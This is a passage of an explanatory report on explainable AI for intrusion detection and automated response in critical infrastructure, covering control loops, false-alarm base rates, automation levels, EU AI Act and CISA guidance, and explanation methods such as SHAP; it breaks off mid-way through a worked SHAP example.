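# Explainability of AI-driven cybersecurity in critical infrastructure: requirements, methods and the evidence on operator trust

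## AI-based intrusion detection and response in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the services that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, fuel and hospitals. These services depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, unlike the office information technology (IT) that handles email and payroll. An intrusion detection system (IDS) watches network traffic, computers or process data and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Many of these systems now use machine learning. Some also propose or carry out a response, such as disconnecting a suspect device from the network.

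A machine-learning detector usually raises an alarm without showing why. Explainability methods try to identify which measurements or traffic features led to the alarm. In practice, an explanation is useful if it helps the operator on shift rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

In 2026 attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, and *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reported that many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet and had default passwords or none. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) links the group behind those attacks to Iran. The group has since moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls at US and UK water and energy organisations, according to *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and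 Wastewater Systems Targeting* (Unit 42, 2026). AI has cut the time and expertise such attacks take, but *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) noted that disruption was still limited as of August, with changes in water pressure in some towns and a reported four-day shutdown of one British power plant. For much of this threat, better passwords are a higher priority than better AI, and detection is needed for the attacks that get past them.

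### How operational technology works, and how security work can stop it

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a pump, valve, breaker or motor, which changes the process. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers and actuators that run a process. The operator is the person who watches the process on a screen and adjusts the set points.

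The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) ranks safety first for OT, followed by availability, integrity and finally confidentiality, which office security traditionally puts first. An office computer can reboot during the workday, but a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. OT commonly lasts 10 to 15 years and can last more than 20, compared with three to five for office equipment, so some of it no longer receives patches. Much of it also has no spare memory or computing power for security software.

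For these reasons, routine security work has stopped physical processes without any attacker being involved. NIST lists several cases. A ping sweep, which checks which addresses on a network respond and is harmless on an office network, made a nine-foot robot arm swing about 180 degrees. Another sweep froze a chip factory's control system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. Consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into its control system and locked it up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. At NASA, a security patch and the reboot it required stopped a large engineering oven. The resulting fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware, and nobody noticed it for three and a half hours because the reboot had also interfered with the alarm. In 2008, an update to one Windows computer forced the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia into a 48-hour emergency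 shutdown because the reboot reset data on the control system and the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water.

People set off all of these accidents, but software that patches, scans or isolates equipment on its own could cause the same kinds of accidents faster.

The response to a real attack can disrupt a service more than the attack itself. In May 2021, ransomware encrypted the IT systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carried over 100 million gallons of fuel a day to the US East Coast. When NIST published its guide, there was still no evidence that the ransomware had directly affected the control systems. The company had shut down the pipeline to contain any damage. That may have been prudent, but somebody had to make the decision with incomplete information, and an AI system would be informing or making decisions of this kind.

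### Two kinds of detector

One common design classifies network flows. A flow is a record of one exchange between two machines, showing which machine contacted which, for how long, and with how many packets and bytes. Engineers collect a large number of flows, label each one as normal or as a particular type of attack, and train a model to reproduce the labels. In use, the model scores every new flow, and the system raises an alert when an attack label scores highest. Such a detector can identify the type of attack, which helps whoever has to respond. However, because it learns from labelled examples, it may classify an attack unlike any in its training data as normal. Attack data is also rare in OT, and what a model learns from it is hard to generalise.

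The main alternative needs no examples of attacks. It is a form of anomaly detection: a model learns what normal operation looks like, and the system flags departures. (The division is not clean, since network detectors can also learn normal traffic in this way.) Fung, Zeng and Bauer, in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), describe the usual version for process data. The state of the plant at time *t*, written *x*(*t*), is the full list of sensor readings and actuator positions. The model takes a window of the previous *h* states, from *x*(*t* − *h*) to *x*(*t* − 1), and predicts the next one, *x̂*(*t*). The system then compares the prediction with the state that it actually observes. One simple way to do so is to add up the differences over every sensor and actuator *j*:

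*E*(*t*) = Σ*ⱼ* | *xⱼ*(*t*) − *x̂ⱼ*(*t*) |

The system raises an alarm when *E*(*t*) exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches smaller manipulations but causes more false alarms from ordinary noise.

In a hypothetical tank one metre deep, a controller starts a pump when the water level falls to 0.50 m and stops it at 0.80 m. The pump is running, and the level has reached 0.75 m and is rising by 0.01 m at each time step. An attacker with access to the network then replaces the true reading with a false one of 0.60 m and holds it there. The controller has no other source of information, so it leaves the pump on, and the water rises past 0.80 m towards the brim.

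The model predicts a level of 0.76 m from a window of past states in which the pump was on and the level rose steadily. The actual reading is 0.60 m, a difference of 0.16. Suppose the inflow meter adds 0.01 of ordinary noise and the pump, which is on as predicted, adds nothing, so the total error is 0.17. If the threshold is 0.05, the alarm sounds at the first false reading, while there is still time to stop the pump.

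A few steps later, the window has begun to fill with false readings of 0.60 m, so the prediction may settle near 0.61 m and the error may shrink to almost nothing while the tank keeps filling. If the attacker had lowered the reading gradually, there might have been no initial jump to detect. Fung and colleagues found that detectors often catch an attack either immediately or well after it has begun.

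The alarm is a single number that is too high. With three signals, the operator can find the abnormal one by eye, but a real plant may have dozens or hundreds, and most proposed detectors of this kind indicate only that the plant as a whole is in an abnormal state. Attribution methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, try to identify the inputs responsible by scoring how much each contributed to the output. These scores are easier to interpret for process data than for network packet statistics, because each process input corresponds to a physical component. If the level sensor has a high score, for example, the operator knows where to look.

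### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare compared with normal events, which limits what even a very accurate detector can do. Suppose 1,000,000 flows cross a network and 100 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal flows | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
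| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of about 10,100 alarms, 99 are real, or just under 1%. Expecting most alarms from a "99% accurate" detector to be real is an example of the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson described its consequences for intrusion detection about two decades ago, and Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still count it among the main causes of alert fatigue.

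Catching more attacks would barely help, because even a detector that caught all 100 would have an alarm list that was 99% false. The share of real alarms depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, which would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 before even half of the alarms were real. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, a hundredth of the 1% in the example above.

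Process detectors can also raise far more false alarms than there are attacks. A plant may go for years without an attack, but a model that checks it once a second makes 86,400 comparisons a day. If one in a thousand exceeded the threshold by chance, the model would raise about 86 false alarms a day, although in practice these would tend to cluster into fewer episodes.

At five minutes each, the 10,098 alarms in the table would take analysts about 840 hours to review. The most practical argument for explanations is that they can reduce this time. An analyst who can see that an alarm came from a scheduled backup can close it in seconds and spend more time on one that came from an unknown machine sending commands to a pump.

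However, explanations save time without reducing accuracy only if they differ between real and false alarms. In the table, the odds that an alarm is real are 99 to 9,999, or about 1 to 101. To bring those odds to even by itself, an explanation would have to show a pattern about 101 times as common among real alarms as among false ones. An explanation that makes every alarm look equally plausible does not change the odds, but it may make the analyst more convinced.

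### Four degrees of automation

How much harm a false alarm can do depends on what follows it. Automated response is an action against a suspected attack that software proposes or carries out, and systems differ in how much they leave to people:

1. Alert only. The software raises the alarm, and a person investigates and decides what to do.
2. Recommend. The software also proposes an action, such as disconnecting the tank's controller from the remote-access network, and a person carries it out or does something else.
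3. Act after approval. The software prepares the action and executes it once a person agrees.
4. Act unless vetoed, or without asking. The software goes ahead by itself, either after a countdown in which a person can stop it or at once.

Going down the list makes the response faster, which is the strongest argument for it at sites such as remote pumping stations where nobody is on duty. The accidents described above are reasons for caution. NIST notes that it may be impossible to isolate a system under attack without affecting operations or safety. It adds that responses can range from doing nothing to shutting down the whole process, and that a focused risk assessment should come before the choice. A sixty-second countdown is too short for that assessment, so the plant would need to have completed one in advance for each action the software can take.

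The purpose of an explanation also depends on the degree of automation. If the system only raises alerts, the explanation helps an operator decide where to look. If an operator must approve the system's actions, the explanation is the main basis for that decision, and the operator may have little time or inclination to look beyond it. If the system acts without approval, the explanation can only help people decide afterwards whether to undo the action and whether to let the system repeat it.

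### Who needs an explanation

The operator has to decide whether to keep the process running, switch to manual control or shut it down, often within minutes. The useful explanation for this decision describes the physical process, for example that a tank's level reading is inconsistent with the pump status and the inflow reading.

The analyst reviews security alerts, usually in a security operations centre (SOC), and decides whether each one indicates an attack, a fault or a false alarm, and whether to escalate it. Larger centres divide this work into tiers. Ndichu and colleagues describe a first tier that sorts alerts, a second that investigates incidents and a third that hunts for threats no alert has caught. When a command triggers an alert, an analyst wants to know which machine sent it, whether that machine had done so before, and what else it did that day.

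Security analysts and control system operators need each other's knowledge to interpret alerts. An analyst may be alarmed that a valve opened at three in the morning on a command from an unfamiliar laptop, when the operator knows that a contractor is testing the valve. NIST therefore insists that OT security staff help interpret the alerts from network monitoring, and recommends a team that includes security specialists, a control engineer and a control system operator.

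The people who maintain the model make a slower decision about whether to retrain it, move the threshold or withdraw it. A single explanation is of little use to them because they need to see patterns across many, for instance that half of last month's false alarms trace back to one flow meter that the plant had replaced. Plants change over the years, and *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, names the drift of process models over time as one of the significant risks of AI in OT.

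An auditor reviews the incident last, perhaps months later, and must decide whether the organisation acted properly. The auditor needs a record of which version of the model was running, what data it had, what explanation was on the screen at the time and who approved the action. The auditor can't use a chart that nobody saved, even if it helped the operator during the incident. At a small water utility, one person may do several of these jobs, but each job still requires a different decision.

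### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's stated confidence in a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person acts on the system's advice, which researchers have to observe. Trust and reliance may not match. An analyst who has little trust in the detector may approve everything it recommends because 300 more alerts are waiting, and an operator who trusts it may still phone the pumping station every time because the procedure requires a call.

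Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Measuring it takes a separate rate for each, because an operator who accepts every alarm always follows the system when it is right but never corrects it when it is wrong.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 alarms, of which 20 are real. Without explanations, she accepts 15 of the real alarms and 20 of the 80 false ones, so she judges 75 alarms correctly. With explanations, she trusts the system more and accepts 19 of the real alarms and 50 of the false ones. Her reliance on the system has risen from 35 accepted alarms to 69, but she now judges only 49 correctly. She follows the system more often when it is right (95% against 75%) but overrules it much less often when it is wrong (37.5% against 75%).

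Whether that is a bad trade depends on what happens when the analyst accepts an alarm. Catching four more attacks may well be worth 30 wasted checks if a colleague just takes a second look, but if accepting an alarm means shutting down a water plant, 30 needless shutdowns could do more damage than the attackers. Trust also matters when the detector raises no alarm, because an operator who trusts it may stop checking the gauges and then have no other warning of the one attack in a hundred that it misses. A questionnaire alone would show only that the analyst now had more confidence in the system, not any of these effects.

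## What laws and official guidance require

Laws and guidelines on AI contain several duties that people often group together as "explainability". A duty to explain means giving the reasons for a particular output, such as an alarm about the water level in a tank. Logging means recording what data the system received and what it did. Documentation describes how the system works in general, including how often it is wrong. Human oversight means that somebody can check the system and stop it. A water company could log every alarm, document the system and have an operator ready to stop it without anyone knowing why a particular alarm went off.

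The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a binding duty to explain, but it does not cover most security tools. Guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends explanations but is voluntary. The main European and North American rules on critical infrastructure security are binding and require logs, risk management and incident reports.

### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

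The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and imposes its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain the output. The article does not require an explanation for every alarm. A provider might comply by showing attribution scores next to each alarm, using an interpretable model, or perhaps just providing good documentation and training.

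Technical standards would normally settle which of these is enough, because the law presumes that a system built to an official "harmonised" standard complies. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports only one such standard for high-risk systems so far. That standard covers quality management, and the others are still in development.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it is not working properly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so the Act does not require a person to approve each action in advance.

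This is close to a legal description of appropriate reliance, since the overseer must be able to use the output and to overrule it. But the Act only requires that people have these abilities. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations help them overrule the right alarms.

The duty to log is more concrete. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an auditor investigates an incident a year later, the deployer may therefore have lawfully deleted the logs.

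Only Article 86 gives anyone a direct right to an explanation. If a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects a person, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article exempts critical infrastructure, so a household that lost its water in an automated shutdown could not use it to find out why.

### Which systems the Act covers

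Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including AI systems that serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Recital 55 of the Act, *Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health, safety and property, but that the infrastructure does not need to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm control in cloud computing centres. It excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding, so the scope of this exclusion depends largely on how authorities and courts read "solely".

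In July 2026 the EU also changed the binding definition of a safety component through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to protect people or property from harm, or if its failure would endanger them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, try to draw the line in practice. For critical infrastructure, the Commission looks for a direct protective function. The system has to detect dangerous situations or urgent maintenance needs, prevent, limit or mitigate physical harm, or supervise another system that does one of these things. Software that merely informs people or improves efficiency does not count. The guidelines give a number of examples:

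| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking water network | Yes | Safety component in the supply of water |
| Cameras, radar and drone control around an electricity site | Yes | Directly protects the physical infrastructure |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
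| Detection of anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | Only enriches the operator's decision-making |
| Warning of a likely power outage | No | One precaution among several, and takes no action itself |
| Monitoring of grid communication networks for intrusions | No | Solely cybersecurity, and independent of the systems that control the grid |
| Honeypot (a decoy for attackers) that neutralises threats in real time | No | Solely cybersecurity |

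Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The Commission includes one system that detects anomalies in grid data and excludes another, because the first supports decisions about critical functions and the second only gives the operator something to check. But an operator may well check an anomaly in order to decide on a shutdown. The Commission also writes that human involvement does not affect classification, yet it excludes the second system partly because an operator checks the anomaly.

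It is also odd that a camera that detects someone climbing a substation's fence is high-risk but software that detects someone breaking into the substation's network is not, since the network intruder may be able to do more damage.

For a system to count as high-risk, the Commission also requires the organisation using it to be a "critical entity", a status that EU governments assign under a separate directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system falls outside the class when an organisation without that status uses it. A small waterworks could therefore run the same detector as a large one and have no right to the transparency that Article 13 requires. It might still benefit in practice, because a vendor with a compliant product for large customers has little reason to make a worse one for small customers.

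### A detector that alerts and one that can close a valve

A detector that reads network traffic at a water plant and alerts an analyst when an unknown laptop contacts a controller is clearly not high-risk. It has no effect on the process and closely resembles the Commission's example of intrusion monitoring for the grid.

A detector that reads process data is harder to classify, even if it only raises alerts. In the tank example, a broken level sensor would set off the same alarm. The model looks like a cybersecurity component if the vendor sells it for detecting attacks, but like the pressure monitoring in recital 55 if the vendor sells it for detecting dangerous water levels. The new definition refers to the system's intended purpose, which the preamble to the Omnibus leaves the provider to determine. Operators' right to a system they can interpret may therefore depend on how the vendor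 describes the product.

If the detector can also close the tank's inlet valve, the classification may change. The Commission lists software that triggers a safe stop in a dangerous condition as a safety component, and closing the valve before the tank overflows fits that description well. The power to act is not decisive by itself, because the honeypot also acts, though on the attacker's connection rather than on the water.

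A detector that can trip a breaker raises a different problem, because a false alarm could cut power to a pumping station or a hospital. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes two alternative ways a system can qualify as a safety component, through its purpose or through the consequences if it fails. Under the second, a detector that can black out a district is a safety component even if its vendor built it only to stop hackers.

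The European Commission's chapter on critical infrastructure suggests the opposite, because it says a system qualifies only if it performs one of the protective functions. The Commission also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, which, read literally, include attackers. The more natural reading is that software that controls a breaker is no longer used "solely" for cybersecurity, and a cautious vendor would assume so. The drafts do not settle the point, and none of their examples is a security tool that operates physical equipment.

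If several AI systems jointly influence a decision, the Commission treats them as one, so a vendor could not avoid the rules by selling an AI detector and an AI response module as separate products. Adding a person who approves each action would not be enough to avoid them either. An independent backup might affect the classification, because the Commission wants it to take account of whether another safeguard would prevent the harm anyway. For example, the case for calling the detector a safety component is weaker if a mechanical float switch stops the pump whenever the tank is full.

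### When the rules apply

The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Union adopted this deferral on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July.

Existing products also have a broad exemption. A provider that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems used by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Since OT often stays in place for 10 to 15 years, exempt detectors could still be running in the 2040s, although few vendors leave software unchanged for that long.

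Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation on the guidelines to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. In September, the Commission still referred to them as drafts on its help page, *Critical Infrastructure*.

Even the final version of the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems will not be binding. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities are likely to follow the Commission's view.

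### What the joint guidance of December 2025 recommends

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote their guidance on AI in OT with the US National Security Agency and FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI in OT generally, from predictive maintenance to threat detection. Unlike the AI Act, it has no exclusion for cybersecurity. Several companies that sell AI-based security products, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it.

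The agencies treat a lack of explainability as a risk in itself. When people cannot follow how a model reached its decision, they find it harder to diagnose and correct errors or audit the system, and the plant may take longer to recover from a failure. The agencies therefore advise operators to ask for outputs with clear documentation of how decisions were made, and to explore interpretable models or explanation tools where possible.

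AI developers built most explanation tools to understand their own models. The agencies call it "an open question" whether these tools are adequate for OT.

The agencies are more definite about human oversight. They say operators should limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anybody notices them. Where AI does change the control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in when, for example, a value crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading. They say large language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions for OT. They also want operators to know the ratio of false alarms to real ones.

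The guidance discusses the loss of human skill at some length. Operators who rely heavily on AI may forget how to run equipment manually, and may miss a hazard that the AI has missed. The remedy is practice in checking the AI against another source, such as a second sensor, a voltage reading, or their own eyes and ears. Such checks do not require an explanation from the AI. In the tank example, if the tank is near enough, an operator learns more by looking at the water than from any attribution score.

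Testing should start on dedicated test equipment, continue on more realistic systems that are not in service, and only then move to the live plant. Once the system is running, the operator should log its inputs and outputs with timestamps, and record the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them apart from those of people or other machines. The agencies also advise setting thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and adding instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to existing safety and incident response plans.

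From vendors, operators should demand:

- contracts that spell out which features of a product use AI, and a list of the product's software components
- information on where the vendor hosts the models and how it uses the plant's data
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- the ability to switch AI features off, and if possible to run the product without a constant internet connection.

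The agencies mention explanations in their advice on staff training and monitoring, but they do not include an explanation for each alarm among the terms to negotiate. This is a weakness because operators can hardly get explanations from a finished product that does not offer them. A utility that wants them has to make them a condition of purchase.

### NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act, NERC CIP and NIST

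NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers organisations in energy, water, health and other essential sectors. Article 21 requires them to manage risk through measures such as incident handling, backups, supply chain security and staff training. Article 23 requires them to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must include the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident.

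This is a duty to explain what happened to the plant. Neither article requires anyone to explain why a detector raised an alarm or missed an attack, although a good explanation could help find the root cause. The directive's preamble encourages using AI to detect attacks and sets no conditions about explanations.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 regulates products with digital elements, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. It classes intrusion detection systems as important products, which need a stricter assessment before sale. The assessment covers whether the product itself is secure, for instance whether it has known exploitable vulnerabilities and receives updates. Products must log relevant internal activity, such as access to data, but the essential requirements do not include giving reasons for an alert. For high-risk AI systems, the EU accepts compliance with this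 law as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but not with its requirements on transparency or human oversight.

In North America, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) bind the owners and operators of the bulk power system. The most relevant is CIP-015-1, which US regulators approved in 2025. It requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their most important control networks, detect anomalous activity, and evaluate it to decide what to do next. It also requires a risk-based rationale for the choice of data to monitor. The standard does not prescribe a method or require a detector's output to include reasons, so a utility could comply by having an analyst investigate an unexplained alarm from scratch.

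NIST has written more about explanations than any of these bodies, but its guidance is voluntary for both utilities and vendors. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. An earlier report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is more specific. Under its principles, a system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs, in a form that the intended user understands. The explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. To follow the last principle, a tank detector would have to indicate when the plant has entered a state unlike anything in the detector's training data.

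### Arguments for and against a legal duty

The case for a duty to explain rests mainly on safety. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate consider insight into a model's reasons critical for safety and regulatory compliance in OT, but they do not call for legislation. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a page that introduces the law to the public, justifies regulation partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. Its examples are job applicants and people who claim benefits, who need reasons to contest unfair treatment. This argument applies to security tools only when an alarm leads to an action that affects people, such as cutting off their water, since hardly anyone otherwise needs to contest an intrusion alarm.

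A legal duty would also help buyers with little bargaining power. A national grid company can refuse to buy a detector that doesn't explain its alerts, but a town with two people running its waterworks will probably take whatever the vendor offers, so advice to negotiate better contracts is of little use to it.

EU legislators have excluded tools used only for security from the high-risk class, though recital 55 gives no reason. When they narrowed the definition of a safety component in 2026, they argued that the old wording risked covering more systems than the danger justified. Businesses have complained about the high-risk rules as a whole. The IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based companies lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. Their request for more time is not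 evidence that vendors object to explaining alarms.

A more serious objection is that the law might require explanations that do not work. If it is unclear whether explanation tools are adequate for OT, a vendor could satisfy a general duty to explain with a convincing chart that does not reflect what the model computed. The analyst might then accept more false alarms than before. Explanations can also help an attacker who gains access to the analyst's screen, because they show which signals the detector reacts to and so which to avoid. The objection that a duty to explain would delay the response is weaker, since software can close a valve in milliseconds and show its reasons afterwards.

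These objections apply much less to a duty to log. A record of the inputs, the output and the model version lets an investigator reconstruct the decision later, possibly with better tools than exist today, and it does not mislead the operator on shift. For a detector that only alerts, the law may need to require only good logs, because an analyst will investigate the alarm anyway. The case for requiring an explanation is much stronger when the software can operate physical equipment, since the people on site may have only minutes to decide whether to undo what it has done. A rule based on whether a tool can move a valve or trip a breaker would also be easier to apply than one based on whether its vendor calls it a safety product or a security product.

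## Types of explanation and how the methods work

An operator who asks why an alarm went off might get a ranked list of sensors, a rule that the plant has broken, a similar incident from last year or a sentence of text. Neither the AI Act nor the joint guidance specifies which of these kinds of explanation a detector should give. The choice matters because the methods behind them measure different things and can give different answers about the same alarm.

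### How taxonomies sort explanations

Most taxonomies first separate interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. A short decision tree is interpretable because an analyst can follow the software's steps. A neural network with millions of parameters is too complex to follow this way, so it needs a post-hoc explanation, in which a second program estimates which inputs influenced the output. *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (Khan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of interpretability. At the highest level a person can work through the whole model, at the middle level they can make sense of each part, and at the lowest they understand only the general procedure. A tree with five questions reaches the highest level, but one with 5,000 is too long to work through, even though each question is still easy to read.

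Taxonomies also separate methods that work on any model from methods tied to one kind of model. A model-agnostic method only feeds inputs to the detector and records the outputs, so a utility could use it on a vendor's product without seeing the product's internals, if the vendor allows enough queries. A model-specific method uses the model's internal structure, such as the branches of a tree. *Explainable AI for cybersecurity automation, intelligence and trustworthiness in digital twin* (Sarker, Janicke and colleagues, 2024) surveys security for virtual copies of physical systems. It describes model-agnostic methods as more flexible but typically less accurate, because they use only inputs and outputs.

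A local explanation covers one decision, such as an alarm about a tank, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Operators and analysts mostly need local explanations, while the people who maintain the model need global ones. One common global method is the partial dependence plot, which varies one input across its range and plots the model's output, averaged over many cases, as a curve. If the curve for a flow meter jumps at a value with no physical significance, for example, the model may have learned a quirk of its training data.

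Methods can also be sorted by the form of explanation they produce. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a study of explanation methods for security software, lists attributions, rules and counterfactuals. Sarker and colleagues instead sort explanations by presentation, as visual, textual or numerical, so the same attribution could appear as a bar chart, a sentence or a column of numbers. Explanations can also take the form of examples, where the software retrieves past cases that resemble the current one.

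Research has concentrated on a small part of this range. Of the 17 methods that Bhusal and colleagues tabulate, 16 explain single decisions. Fifteen produce attributions, one produces rules and one produces counterfactuals.

### Where the taxonomies agree and what they leave out

Sarker and colleagues sort explanation methods along five axes: how transparent the model is, whether the method is tied to one kind of model, what form the information takes, whether the scope is global or local, and at what stage of development the method is used. The stage can be before training (when developers examine the data), during modelling, or afterwards. They also add a "cohort" scope, in which developers compare a model with similar ones trained on other data or with other settings.

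The published version of *Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for Industry 5.0 and Adversarial XAI* (Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 135 studies and uses nearly the same axes as Sarker and colleagues, apart from form. It shares their main distinctions between interpretable and post-hoc, local and global, and model-agnostic and model-specific methods.

The papers agree less about where particular methods belong. Sarker and colleagues give SHAP as an example of a global method, Bhusal and colleagues list it as local, and the Industry 5.0 review counts it as both. The review's classification is more convincing, because SHAP scores the inputs to one decision but developers can average the scores over thousands of decisions. The review is inconsistent about random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It lists them among the interpretable models but puts ensembles,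 which include random forests, among the models that need post-hoc methods. Its "pre-modelling" category also includes several studies that select a few informative inputs before training but then use SHAP or LIME on the trained model. A buyer should therefore ask how a product computes its explanations, because a label such as "interpretable" may mean little.

In *Multi-aspect rule-based AI*, a paper on critical infrastructure, Sarker, Janicke and colleagues (2024) classify rules by whether they come from human expertise, data, or both. They prefer rules to black-box models because people can read the rules. A rule's origin also affects accountability. An auditor can ask an engineer about a rule the engineer wrote, but a rule that software found in past data may have no justification except that it fitted the data.

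None of these three taxonomies classifies explanations by the reader's task. An explanation can be post-hoc, local, model-agnostic and numerical and still be useless to an operator who has two minutes to decide whether to stop a pump. This gap may partly reflect the studies behind the taxonomies. Only 23 of the 135 studies in the Industry 5.0 review dealt explicitly with industrial environments and used data from them, while 78 used established benchmarks, most of which have no physical process to explain.

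*Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* (2026) does consider the reader. It reviews 40 studies of control system security, with a focus on detectors that combine known attack patterns with anomaly detection. It matches explanations to three roles according to how much time people have:

- Operators have seconds to minutes and need a short reason that tells them what to do.
- Control engineers have minutes to hours and can use chains of causes and counterfactuals.
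- SOC analysts who write reports can use longer narratives and example cases.

This is more useful for choosing a product than another list of algorithms, but it is mostly a proposal. Only two of the ten recent control system detectors the review compares used explanation methods.

None of these schemes covers the response action. Sarker and colleagues mention software that blocks attacks automatically, but only as an application of AI. The hybrid detection review calls for "prescriptive" reasons for operators, but its example lists only the top contributing features and a confidence level, with no recommended action. A high score for the level sensor may explain the alarm, but it does not explain why the software proposes closing the inlet valve instead of stopping the pump. To judge that proposal, the operator would need to know the alternatives, what each would do to the process, and whether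 it can be undone.

### SHAP

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the model's inputs. The payout is the difference between the model's output for the actual case and its output when none of the inputs are known. For any set *S* of inputs, *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The score of input *i*, its Shapley value, is

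*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, including the empty set. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* joins *S*. The first bracket is a weight. If the inputs became known one at a time in random order, it would be the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* came before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that *i* makes over all possible orders.

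Suppose a network detector raises an alarm about a command at a water plant. Input A is that the command came from an unfamiliar laptop, and input B is that it changes a setting on a pump controller. The alarm score depends on which of these are known:

| Known inputs | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.40 |
| B only | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.90 |

With two inputs there are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40, and B then raises it to 0.90. If B comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, and A then raises it to 0.90.

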